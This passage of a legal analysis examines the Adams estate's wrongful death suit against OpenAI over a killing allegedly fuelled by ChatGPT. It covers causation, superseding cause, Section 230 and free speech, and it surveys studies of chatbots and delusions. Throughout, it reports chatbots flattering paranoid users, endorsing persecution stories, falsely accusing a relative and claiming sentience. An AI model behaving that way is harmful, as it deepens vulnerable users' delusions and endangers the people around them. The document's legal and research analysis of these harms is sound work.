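The estate must prove that the chatbot more likely than not caused the killing. Jurors may rely on common sense about how people behave when deciding this. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, however, the judge must rule against the estate rather than let the jury decide.

### An illness that would have run its course

OpenAI would begin its account in 2018, when Soelberg's mental health declined, years before he talked to ChatGPT. People with psychosis attacked relatives long before chatbots existed, and they often come to fear the people they live with. Soelberg brought up the idea of poisoning himself. If ChatGPT had disagreed with him, he might have ignored it or found another chatbot, a website or a friend that agreed.

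The psychiatric definition of a delusion gives this account some support. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in the face of conflicting evidence. By that definition, a sensible answer about the printer might have made no difference.

The law also lets a manufacturer argue that an injury would have happened without the defect. In *Soule*, a driver blamed a defect in her car for her broken ankles, and General Motors argued that the collision would have broken them anyway. The Supreme Court of California held that the jury should have received a specific instruction on that defense, but it let the verdict for the driver stand. OpenAI could ask for a similar instruction on whether Soelberg's illness would have led to the killing without the chatbot.

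Adams's estate can answer that Soelberg had been unwell for about seven years and killed her only after months of intensive conversations with the chatbot. By itself, this timing is weak evidence that the chatbot caused the killing. Psychosis can worsen without a chatbot, and a man who is getting worse may spend more time talking to one.

### A delusion that acquired a target

The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's delusions and helped direct them at his mother, as Fortune reported. The second alleged contribution is easier to connect to her death. The bank says in the complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, that the last thing anyone should do with a paranoid person is "hand them a target".

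This answers much of the argument from fixed beliefs. Soelberg could have gone on believing in a conspiracy without believing that his mother was part of it, and he would then have had less reason to attack her. The estate therefore does not have to show that a better chatbot would have cured him. This reply is strongest if the printer exchange came before he accused her of poisoning him. If he already thought she had tried to kill him, being told that she was also spying on him may have changed little. Published accounts do not make the order clear.

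The estate's other allegations involve much longer chains of events than the allegation that ChatGPT should have answered differently. If the estate argues that OpenAI should have detected Soelberg's psychosis, it has to show what the company's staff would have done next and how Soelberg or the police would have responded. The plaintiff in *State Department of State Hospitals v. Superior Court* (2015) faced a similar problem. A man had murdered her 15-year-old sister days after leaving prison, and she argued that the state should have had two experts evaluate him before his release instead of one. The California Supreme Court held that she could not prove causation, because several people would have had to exercise their own judgment before anyone could have kept him confined.

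### What the records and experts could show

The videos Soelberg posted cannot settle which account is right. Other evidence could make one of them much more likely:

| Evidence | What would help Adams's estate | What would help OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat logs | ChatGPT accused Adams first, and he became more hostile to her afterward | He had accused her repeatedly before ChatGPT agreed |
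| Chats from the last days | He discussed her as an enemy shortly before the killing | He had stopped using ChatGPT, or was talking about something else |
| Medical records | No earlier delusions about his family | Earlier threats against his mother, or treatment he had recently stopped |
| Toxicology and police files | No sign of intoxication or another dispute | Heavy drinking, or a quarrel over money or the house |
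| Other accounts and devices | ChatGPT was his main source of support for the plot | Other people, websites or chatbots were confirming it too |
| Relatives and friends | He changed sharply in early 2025 | He had been declining steadily for years |

The medical records may be difficult for the bank to obtain. Under California's Evidence Code, a patient's right to keep conversations with a psychotherapist private passes when he dies to his personal representative, who in Soelberg's case is Emily Lyons. She will probably have to disclose relevant records in her own suit, because she has put his mental condition in dispute there. It is less clear that Adams's estate could force her to disclose them in its own suit.

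California requires expert testimony on causation when the question is too complex for common experience, and the effect of a chatbot on psychosis probably is. A forensic psychiatrist could reconstruct Soelberg's state of mind from the records, although nobody can interview him. The expert would need to explain why his illness led to this attack when it had not led to one before. California judges can exclude speculative expert opinions, so a general belief that chatbots are dangerous would not be enough.

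A computer scientist could test the other half of the causal claim. The expert would give the version of GPT-4o that Soelberg used his messages, along with whatever ChatGPT had stored about him, then repeat the test with the old rule on false premises restored. A model can answer the same message differently each time, so each test would need many runs. Suppose an accusation against Adams appeared in 60 of 100 runs without the rule and in five of 100 with it. That would be good evidence that the design produced the accusation, but the psychiatrist would still have to connect the accusation to the killing.

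### Experiments on chatbots and delusions

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) ran tests of this kind on eight language models, using 16 scripted conversations, each with 12 messages from an invented user whose delusion was growing. Each reply received a score from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for amplifying it. The average was 0.91, close to the score of 1 for going along with it. The models offered a safety intervention in about 37 percent of the replies where one was appropriate, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they offered none. The models did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion or at a harmful plan.

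That last result is useful to Adams's estate because Soelberg allegedly expressed only unease about the printer. But the scripts covered romantic attachment, grandiosity and hidden messages, none of which closely matches a belief that a relative is plotting murder. The researchers acknowledged that their scenarios might not cover the full range of delusions.

Luke Nicholls and colleagues tested GPT-4o itself in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026). They gave five models the same delusional conversation at three lengths, and people rated the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier and less protective replies than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Those three tended to get worse as the conversation grew longer, while the other two became more protective. This supports the claim that months of accumulated conversation can affect a model's replies. It also suggests that the problem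 is not inherent in chatbots, though the two safer models were not available in August 2025.

*DelusionEval* (2026) points out that all 200 test prompts in that study came from one simulated conversation. It also criticizes earlier tests of delusion-related behavior for using no real conversations. It cites a comparison of ChatGPT's answers on its website with those from the API, the connection that software developers use. An expert in the Adams suit would have to be careful about relying on API tests, because Soelberg talked to the consumer product, which had its own instructions and memory.

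Experts could also apply a published standard to the replies Soelberg received. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), researchers had language models grade replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The models were instructed to count a reply as validating a delusion if it endorsed the idea that the user was in danger or under surveillance, but not if it only sympathized with the user's fear. The alleged reply about the printer would clearly fail this test. A reply could also fail a separate question if it labeled the user paranoid or tried to diagnose him.

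Unlike these tests, a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how AI responses affect people's judgments and intentions. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, the researchers compared the effects of flattering and less flattering responses to conflicts with other people, including real conflicts from the participants' own lives. People who received flattering responses became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. This is the best evidence that an agreeable chatbot can turn a user against someone else. But being less willing to repair a relationship is very different from being violent, and the study was not about people with psychosis.

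### Patients and real conversations

Case reports describe actual patients, whose symptoms usually have several possible causes. Joseph Pierre and colleagues reported in 2025 on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot told her she was not crazy, much as ChatGPT allegedly told Soelberg. She had also been taking prescription stimulants and going without sleep, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

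*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin attribute the episode itself to substances. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot in the three months before she reached hospital. The chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, confusion and total insomnia, and doctors investigated physical causes.

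These reports make it plausible that a chatbot can strengthen a delusion or supply some of its content. They cannot show how often this happens or how the patients would have fared without a chatbot. Reviews that collect such reports have the same limits, and they may include fewer patients than their case counts suggest. For example, two of the numbered "cases" in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* are an expert commentary and another review.

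Danish researchers, including Søren Dinesen Østergaard, searched the hospital records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and in 2026 reported 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, in some cases by worsening delusions. Clinicians had not asked every patient about chatbots, so the true number could be much higher. The records also could not establish that chatbots caused the harm.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Jared Moore and colleagues examined 391,562 messages exchanged between chatbots and 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 percent of the users' messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of theirs. These percentages do not describe ordinary users, because the researchers chose people who reported harm.

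A 2026 Anthropic study used a much broader sample of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand showed a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Examples included confirming stories of persecution and passing firm moral judgments on other people, similar to what ChatGPT allegedly did to Adams. The researchers could not follow users after the conversations ended, so they could not tell how many acted on what they had read.

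### From people in general to Soelberg

Lawyers for the other California plaintiffs assert, in the petition attached to the Superior Court of California's coordination order, that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". The evidence does not yet establish this broad claim, at least for people with no other risk factor. Adams's estate does not need it to be true, because Soelberg was already ill. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) offer a more modest explanation in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that fits the estate's case better. They propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements to produce delusional ideas, though they call this mechanism provisional.

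Even good evidence about people in general would not settle whether the chatbot caused this killing. In a 1995 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a federal appeals court applying California law held that parents who relied on population studies to blame a drug for birth defects had to show that it more than doubled the risk. If a product multiplies a risk by *R*, the share of cases among its users that would not have happened without it is roughly (*R* − 1) / *R*, which is more than half only when *R* is greater than 2.

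In an example with invented figures, three in 10,000 men with Soelberg's condition would seriously attack a relative within a year. If conversations with a sycophantic chatbot raised that number to four, the chatbot would have caused one in four attacks, so it probably would not have caused any particular attack. If the number rose to nine, the chatbot would have caused six in nine, or 67 percent. No published study appears to have measured whether chatbots increase violence by people with psychosis.

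The estate can still prove its case with evidence about Soelberg himself. A chat log showing that he trusted his mother until ChatGPT accused her would be more persuasive than a population study. The estate also should not have to identify which message led him to kill. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), an asbestos case, the Supreme Court of California held that plaintiffs need not prove which fibers started the cancer. OpenAI would answer that scientists already knew asbestos causes cancer, whereas nobody has shown that chatbots cause killings.

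On the public record, the estate has a plausible case on factual causation but has not yet shown that its account is the more likely one. The chatbot's alleged accusations against the victim clearly link the product to her, but Soelberg's illness and his own story about the poisoning could also explain the killing, and jurors cannot rule that out without the logs and medical records.

### When a crime breaks the chain

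If the estate proves factual causation, OpenAI can still argue that Soelberg's crime was a superseding cause. California's rules come largely from the Restatement of Torts. The California Supreme Court accepted the rules in sections 442 to 453 of the first edition in 1961, as the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) notes. In the second edition, the important sections are these:

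| Section | Rule | Bearing on Adams |
|---|---|---|
| 442 | Lists six considerations for deciding whether a later force is superseding | Both sides can use it |
| 442A | A later force does not break the chain if the defendant foreseeably increased the risk of it | Helps the estate if ChatGPT made violence more likely |
| 442B | A later force does not matter if it causes the harm the defendant risked, except for deliberate harm outside that risk | The killing was deliberate, so the dispute is over the risk |
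| 443–445 | Normal reactions, including acts from fear or to avert danger, do not break the chain | He may have thought he was in danger, but a killing is hard to call normal |
| 447 | Another person's negligence often does not break the chain | Does not cover a deliberate killing |
| 448 | A deliberate crime breaks the chain if the defendant only provided the opportunity, unless the defendant should have realized that such a crime was likely | Best section for OpenAI |
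| 449 | A crime does not break the chain if the likelihood of it is part of what made the defendant careless | Best section for the estate |

Section 449 prevents absurd results, such as letting a bodyguard who falls asleep escape liability by blaming the attacker, when the possibility of an attack was the reason to stay awake. The newer third edition applies the same idea to all later causes. Its section 34, quoted in Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

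The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025) turns these rules into a defense to negligence claims. OpenAI would have to prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation it created to commit this type of crime. An earlier decision quoted in the notes is less favorable to plaintiffs, because it treats a crime as superseding unless it involves a "particular and foreseeable hazard" to a member of a foreseeable class.

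### Whether the killing was a superseding cause

Adams's estate would rely on section 449 to argue that ChatGPT's alleged replies were careless because of the danger of violence. It would add that Adams belonged to a foreseeable class of victims, since she lived with her son and ChatGPT had allegedly accused her.

*Landeros v. Flood* (1976) is a helpful precedent for the estate on deliberate violence at home. A doctor allegedly failed to recognize that a baby's injuries were signs of abuse and sent her home, where her mother and the mother's partner hurt her again. The California Supreme Court refused to rule that the later abuse was necessarily a superseding cause, and said the plaintiff could try to prove that the doctor should have foreseen it. But the doctor had physical evidence of earlier violence, while nothing made public shows that Soelberg had attacked his mother before.

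OpenAI would describe the risk as misinformation, bad decisions or worse mental health, not murder. It would also rely on section 448 and argue that it did not even provide an opportunity for the crime, since Soelberg lived with his mother and needed nothing from ChatGPT to attack her.

That last argument may be weaker than it seems. Section 448 is mostly about people who exploit an opportunity, such as a thief who finds a car unlocked. The estate alleges that ChatGPT gave Soelberg a reason to kill, which is a closer connection to the crime than giving him an opportunity.

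The considerations in section 442 do not all favor the same side. It helps OpenAI that a third person committed the killing, that the act was wrongful, and that it was about as serious as a wrong can be. Whether the killing was independent of the situation ChatGPT created depends on the logs. Jurors would also consider whether the killing was "extraordinary". In *Campodonico v. State Auto Parks* (1970), an appeals court said the word should mean unforeseeable. If it meant something an ordinary person would not do, almost every serious crime would qualify.

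Soelberg's illness complicates both sides' arguments. The sicker he was, the more easily OpenAI can argue that he would have killed his mother anyway. But severe psychosis also makes the killing look less like an independent choice and more like a foreseeable response to being told that she was his enemy. OpenAI will find it awkward to tell jurors both that his violence was inevitable and that nobody could have expected it. The estate must present him as unstable enough to be dangerous but not so unstable that ChatGPT made no difference.

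The estate's strict liability claim may face a lower barrier. In the California Court of Appeal's *Collins v. Navistar, Inc* (2013), a 15-year-old threw concrete through a truck's windshield and severely injured the driver. The driver and his wife claimed the windshield was badly designed. The jury found that the truck's maker could not have foreseen anyone taking advantage of its conduct to commit such a crime. The appeals court ordered a new trial because that test comes from negligence law rather than strict liability. A windshield has to withstand foreseeable objects, whether they fall from a passing truck or a criminal throws them.

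Under *Collins*, OpenAI should not win the product claim just because Soelberg committed a crime. It would still win if his crime caused harm of a kind and degree far beyond the risk it should have foreseen. OpenAI can also point out that a windshield is meant to keep objects away from the driver, while ChatGPT is not meant to protect its users' relatives.

The court in *Collins* distinguished several cases that OpenAI might cite. In one, a stranger murdered a driver after a failed tire left her stranded. In another, terrorists used fertilizer to make the Oklahoma City bomb. The estate has a good reply to both cases. The tire had nothing to do with the murderer's motive, and the bombers were misusing the fertilizer. If the estate's allegations are right, ChatGPT shaped the killer's motive while he was using it much as OpenAI intended.

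Connecticut law would probably lead to a similar argument. In *Brenda Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc., et al* (2019), a taxi driver left his key in the ignition and two teenagers stole the cab. One of them drove it onto a sidewalk and hit Snell. The Connecticut Supreme Court kept the superseding cause defense for intentional and criminally reckless acts, but held that it fails if the harm was within the scope of the risk the defendant created. The jurors had found both that the driver's negligence was a proximate cause of Snell's injuries and that the accident was outside the risk he had created. The court ordered a new trial because these findings contradicted each other.

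In either state, a jury would normally decide this question, and a judge could decide it instead only if there was just one reasonable answer. If the estate proves that ChatGPT accused Adams and that the accusation influenced her son, a judge would find it hard to rule that the killing was unforeseeable as a matter of law. OpenAI has a much better chance if the estate proves only that ChatGPT flattered him and let him talk.

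### California's ban on blaming the AI

OpenAI might also try to distance itself from the reply about the printer by arguing that ChatGPT produced it independently. California has since restricted that argument with Assembly Bill 316. The bill became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

A new California law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from claiming as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present other defenses, evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence of anyone else's fault. Business groups had worried that the bill would exclude such evidence, and legislators amended it in September 2025 to clarify what defendants could still present.

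OpenAI can therefore still make its main arguments, which are that Soelberg's illness caused the killing, that his crime was unforeseeable and that he was at fault. It is less clear whether the company can offer evidence that its engineers could not have predicted ChatGPT's reply about the printer. The section allows evidence about foreseeability, but this evidence comes close to the banned argument that ChatGPT acted by itself.

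The section may also not cover Adams's death, which happened almost five months before the section took effect. It does not mention earlier events, and under section 3 of the Civil Code, no part of the code is retroactive unless expressly declared to be. However, the California Supreme Court has distinguished changes to how courts conduct a trial from changes to the legal consequences of past conduct. In *Tapia v. Superior Court* (1991), it applied new trial procedures to a crime committed before they took effect. In *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004), it refused to apply a new law to an earlier workplace accident because the law would have broadened the defendant's duty of care.

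Adams's estate would say that section 1714.46 controls only what a defendant may argue at a trial that has not yet begun. OpenAI would reply that removing a complete defense changes its liability for events in August 2025. OpenAI's reading seems somewhat stronger if the defense existed before 2026, but that is doubtful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) found no example of a defendant using it successfully. The committee's one example of an attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay a passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars. A California judge could reject the same argument from OpenAI without relying on section 1714.46.

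## Whether Section 230 or free speech protects OpenAI

Even if Suzanne Adams's estate proves that OpenAI helped cause her death, the company may have two defenses under federal law, which overrides state law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. The First Amendment limits when a court can award damages for the effects of speech. Either defense could end the suit at the pleading stage, before the estate gets the chat logs.

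### The requirements of Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after a New York judge had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory posts because it screened what people wrote. The ruling gave other services a reason not to moderate at all. The Fourth Circuit's *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Carolinas and nearby states, lists three things a defendant must show to get immunity:

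1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The claim holds it responsible as the publisher or speaker of information.
3. Another "information content provider" supplied that information.

The serious dispute under Section 230 is over who supplied the words ChatGPT wrote to Stein-Erik Soelberg. OpenAI can probably show that it provides an interactive computer service, since the definition covers almost anything that gives many users access to a server. It can also argue that the estate is suing over publication, because the estate's best allegations are about what ChatGPT wrote.

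OpenAI has already said in its answer to the *Raine* complaint that Section 230 bars the family's claims, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, 1001rss' copy of an NBC News report. It is unclear whether the company has raised this defense in the Adams suit or the Soelberg estate suit. *Raine* and the Adams suit are now in the same coordinated proceeding, so a ruling on the defense in one would probably settle it in the other.

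OpenAI has not always seemed keen to use Section 230 as a defense. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he did not think it was the right framework for the technology. When the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI that year over false statements ChatGPT had generated about him, the company did not rely on the statute in its motion to dismiss.

### Who supplied ChatGPT's words

Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it. One piece of content can therefore have several providers, as dissenting judges pointed out in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an appeal in New York's Appellate Division, Fourth Department, over the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo. OpenAI would lose its immunity for a reply that it helped to create, even if Soelberg's message had prompted the reply.

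Adams's estate can argue nobody else wrote the sentence about the printer, since no website had accused Soelberg's mother of spying on him. In an ordinary Section 230 case, the victim can at least try to sue the person who wrote the post. If the statute covered ChatGPT's own sentences, there would often be no other author to sue. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, have said it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same in a passing remark at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*.

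OpenAI's contrary argument is that a language model reworks what other people have supplied. It learned from text that millions of people wrote, and it produces nothing until a user types something. Courts have protected services that process other people's words automatically. The Fourth Circuit cited a case in which Google kept its immunity even though its software had removed spaces and changed the font in a search result. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024) reports that OpenAI described ChatGPT in that case as "a private drafting tool" and pointed to terms of use under which users own and are responsible for their outputs.

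This argument seems weak when ChatGPT says something new. Removing spaces from a sentence does not change who wrote it, and neither does a contract about who owns the text. Every author also learns from other people's writing. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a website becomes a provider of the content if it materially contributes to what makes that content unlawful. Telling a frightened man that his mother is using a printer against him would almost certainly be a material contribution.

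OpenAI's chances are better for some other kinds of reply, and a judge could sort them individually:

| What ChatGPT wrote | Who supplied the content | Likely immunity |
|---|---|---|
| A passage copied from a website | The website's author | Probably yes |
| An accurate summary of that passage | Mostly the website's author | Uncertain |
| Soelberg's poisoning story, repeated back to him | Soelberg | Possible |
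| Agreement that the poisoning was part of an assassination plot | Soelberg and ChatGPT | Probably not |
| The accusation about the printer | ChatGPT, if the estate is right | Very unlikely |

The estate's failure-to-warn claim may avoid Section 230 for a different reason. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the same western appeals court let a woman sue the owner of a networking website for not warning her about two rapists who used it to find victims. Her claim did not require the website to remove or edit anyone's posts. Adams's estate could likewise argue that warning families would not have required OpenAI to censor what users wrote.

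Daily Journal reports that Section 230 does not protect AI companies in wrongful death cases. That is probably right when the model generated the harmful text, but no appeals court appears to have decided the question.

### Users radicalized on social media

Companies have successfully used Section 230 as a defense against lawsuits by relatives of people murdered by radicalized users. *M.P.* concerned Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015. The daughter of one victim, the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, was there when Roof killed him. She sued Facebook, alleging that its algorithm had fed Roof white supremacist material because extreme content kept users engaged.

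She called the algorithm a defective product, but the Fourth Circuit held that the label made no difference, because she could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without pointing to the content it promoted, which other people had written. Judge Barbara Keenan compared Facebook to a newspaper choosing stories for its front page.

The court separately held that the state claims failed because the daughter had not adequately alleged causation. She did not say how much time Roof had spent on Facebook or give facts connecting his use of it to the murders. Adams's estate can allege much more, because it can describe months of conversations and quote replies about the woman Soelberg killed.

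Judge Allison Rushing dissented in part, and her opinion may help the estate more than the majority's helps OpenAI. She agreed that Facebook was immune for ranking other people's posts, but thought that when it recommends a group under the heading "Groups You Should Join", the recommendation is Facebook's own speech, even if it is based on the user's activity. ChatGPT's replies also drew on what Soelberg had told it, and they went well beyond recommending a group. The majority did not reject her view of group recommendations. It said the daughter had not alleged that Facebook recommended a specific hate group to Roof.

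The Buffalo case ended the same way. A teenager killed ten people and wounded three at a grocery store in a mostly Black neighborhood in May 2022. Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and other companies, saying that their platforms were designed to be addictive and had fed the shooter racist content. The trial judge let the claims go ahead, but the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, dismissed them 3–2 in July 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *NY Court Avoids ‘Can of Worms’ With Algorithm Liability Decision*, 2025).

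The majority observed that nobody could plausibly claim the killer would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos, so the claims depended on the racist content, which other people had posted. Dissenting judges thought the plaintiffs could sue over features such as nighttime notifications without relying on content.

Adams's estate would not pass the cat-video test either. Hundreds of hours of conversation about cooking would probably not have led Soelberg to kill his mother, so the estate cannot claim that its case is unrelated to content. But it should not need to, because the companies in both shooting cases won on the ground that other people had supplied the content, and OpenAI would have to prove the same about ChatGPT's replies.

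*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) shows that a company can lose Section 230 protection when it built the harmful feature itself. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 after their car left the road at more than 110 miles an hour. One of them had opened Snapchat's "Speed Filter", which displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. Parents of two of the men alleged that users believed Snapchat would reward them for going over 100. The Ninth Circuit rejected Snap's Section 230 defense because the duty to design a safe product was separate from publishing, and because Snap had made the filter. The court added that Section 230 would have barred the parents from suing Snap for showing other users' videos of dangerous driving.

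Wentworth Maynard, who was not using the app, also sued over the same filter. He was badly injured in Georgia in 2015 when a driver, allegedly using the filter to record a speed of over 100 miles an hour, hit his car. A Georgia appeals court held in 2018 that Section 230 did not bar his claim, and in 2022 the state's Supreme Court let the design claim continue. Maynard's case is good support for letting non-users rely on *Lemmon*. But a speedometer does not express an idea, so these decisions help the estate more with Section 230 than with the First Amendment.

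The main appeals have not resolved the disagreement among courts. On 6 October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear *M.P.*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025). That ended the daughter's suit but did not endorse the lower court's reasoning. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court had ruled the other way, treating an algorithm's recommendations as TikTok's own speech. TikTok then dropped its appeal to the Supreme Court, Goldman notes in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*. In New York, two dissents on a point of law can give the losing side a right to appeal to the state's highest court, but it is unclear whether the Buffalo plaintiffs appealed.

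None of these decisions binds the judge in the Adams suit. California's Supreme Court read the statute broadly in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), protecting a woman who had reposted another person's defamatory article. It also said that enough active involvement in creating a posting could make someone liable as an original source. California's trial courts have been fairly willing to let design claims proceed. Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that a state judge again rejected social media companies' Section 230 defense and sent three cases towards trial.

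Section 230 still protects companies when the harmful material plainly comes from someone else. A federal judge in California recently held that it barred claims over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's store, although the plaintiffs may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

### Incitement and media blamed for violence

If the Section 230 defense fails because the chatbot's words are OpenAI's own, the company can argue that the First Amendment protects those words. The amendment restricts governments, but since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) the Supreme Court has also applied it to private lawsuits, because a large damages award can deter people from speaking just as a fine can.

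The best-known limit on speech about violence comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, was convicted under an Ohio law after he spoke at a filmed rally about possible revenge. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction, holding that a state may not punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking unless the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court overturned a protester's conviction partly because his words at most urged illegal action at some indefinite time.

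Adams's estate would probably lose if it had to meet this test. Soelberg's public chats do not mention killing his mother, and a false belief about a printer is not a call to immediate violence. The estate would also have to show that somebody intended the violence, and nobody suggests that OpenAI did. Even if the unpublished logs contain a message urging him to attack her, the estate would still have to prove intent. It therefore needs to persuade the judge that a different rule applies.

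California courts have used the incitement test when people blamed the media for violence. *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981) concerned a nine-year-old girl whom a group of minors sexually assaulted in San Francisco four days after NBC broadcast a film with a similar scene. Her lawyer admitted that the film did not incite the attack but argued that NBC had been negligent. The appeals court ruled for NBC, reasoning that networks that feared negligence suits would censor themselves and adults would lose access to serious drama.

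The court in *McCollum* took the same approach in the suit over Ozzy Osbourne's music, holding that his lyrics were neither aimed at causing an immediate suicide nor likely to cause one. It thought listeners do not take song lyrics as literal orders, and Osbourne had recorded the music years before the young man died.

OpenAI can argue that these decisions protect it for the same reason. ChatGPT discusses crime, war, family quarrels and mental illness with hundreds of millions of people, and a rule that made OpenAI pay whenever somebody reacted violently could make its answers useless. This argument is stronger against liability for upsetting or gloomy conversation than against liability for making things up about a user's mother.

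The estate's best California authority is again *Weirum*. The state's Supreme Court rejected the radio station's First Amendment defense in a few sentences, reasoning that words can be a basis for liability when they cause physical injury. The court in *Olivia N.* distinguished *Weirum* because the station had encouraged its listeners to race, whereas NBC had only shown a drama. ChatGPT's conduct falls between the two, since it apparently did not encourage an attack but did tell Soelberg things about his own life without any basis.

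*Rice v. Paladin* (1997) shows that speech can also lose protection without meeting the incitement test. James Perry murdered three people in Maryland in 1993, after a man hired him to kill the man's former wife and their son. Perry used a manual for contract killers, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin Press. For the purposes of its motion, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book and that the book had helped Perry. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar a claim for aiding and abetting, because detailed instructions for a crime differ from abstract support for it. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, and Paladin later settled.

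*Rice* is less useful in the Soelberg case than in suits claiming that ChatGPT gave a killer practical help, such as the North Carolina murder-plot suit, because Soelberg did not ask for instructions. The court in *Rice* also relied heavily on Paladin's intent, and OpenAI is very unlikely to make a concession like Paladin's. The court suggested that news reports and entertainment would usually keep their protection even if a criminal copied them.

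### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

All of those cases involved a human speaker. In *Garcia*, the suit over a 14-year-old's suicide, Character.AI had to argue first that the First Amendment covered what its chatbot wrote. It said the amendment barred all the private injury claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Daily Journal reports that the company relied on the public's right to receive speech. This was sensible because it did not depend on a chatbot having rights of its own.

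Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground on 21 May 2025. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. Harrison Dupré's *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit* quotes her explanation that the defendants had not said "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM is a large language model, the kind of program behind Character.AI and ChatGPT.

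Conway found only that Character.AI's First Amendment argument was inadequate at an early stage, before either side had presented evidence about how the chatbot worked. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) could suggest by its title that she had settled the question. Payne (2025) was more careful, writing for the Associated Press in *In lawsuit over teen’s death, judge rejects arguments* that the defense had failed "at least for now". Character.AI also stressed that Conway had not ruled on all its arguments, and the case settled before she had to. Her order is one federal trial judge's opinion, and a California judge is free to disagree with it.

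There are good reasons to disagree with part of it. People read a chatbot's answers for the same reasons they read books, and a law banning ChatGPT from criticizing the president would surely raise a First Amendment problem. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, supported an immediate appeal in *Garcia*, arguing in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that a model's output is expression by both the developer and the user.

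FIRE's argument would weaken OpenAI's Section 230 defense, because if ChatGPT's answers express the company's choices, it is hard to say that somebody else supplied them. Adams's estate has the reverse problem, because it wants the printer reply to be OpenAI's own when answering the Section 230 defense but nobody's speech when answering the free speech defense. The estate's two positions are easier to reconcile, because Section 230 refers to "information", and a company can create information without meaning to express anything. A malfunctioning altimeter, for example, creates false information.

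In *Patterson*, the majority of the Appellate Division, Fourth Department thought that social media companies won either way. Section 230 protected them if the recommended posts were other people's content, and the First Amendment protected them if the recommendations were their own speech. The court called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging other people's speech is itself expressive.

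That reasoning helps OpenAI less than it helped Meta. The Buffalo plaintiffs had conceded that the racist posts were constitutionally protected, and nobody has conceded that about ChatGPT's accusation against Adams. Newspapers also have full First Amendment rights and still pay damages for libel. *Moody* left open how the amendment applies to feeds that respond only to what users do, without applying any standards of the platform's own. The estate could argue that a sycophantic chatbot is similar, since it gives users whatever they seem to want and doesn't express any view of OpenAI's.

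### The Florida State arguments

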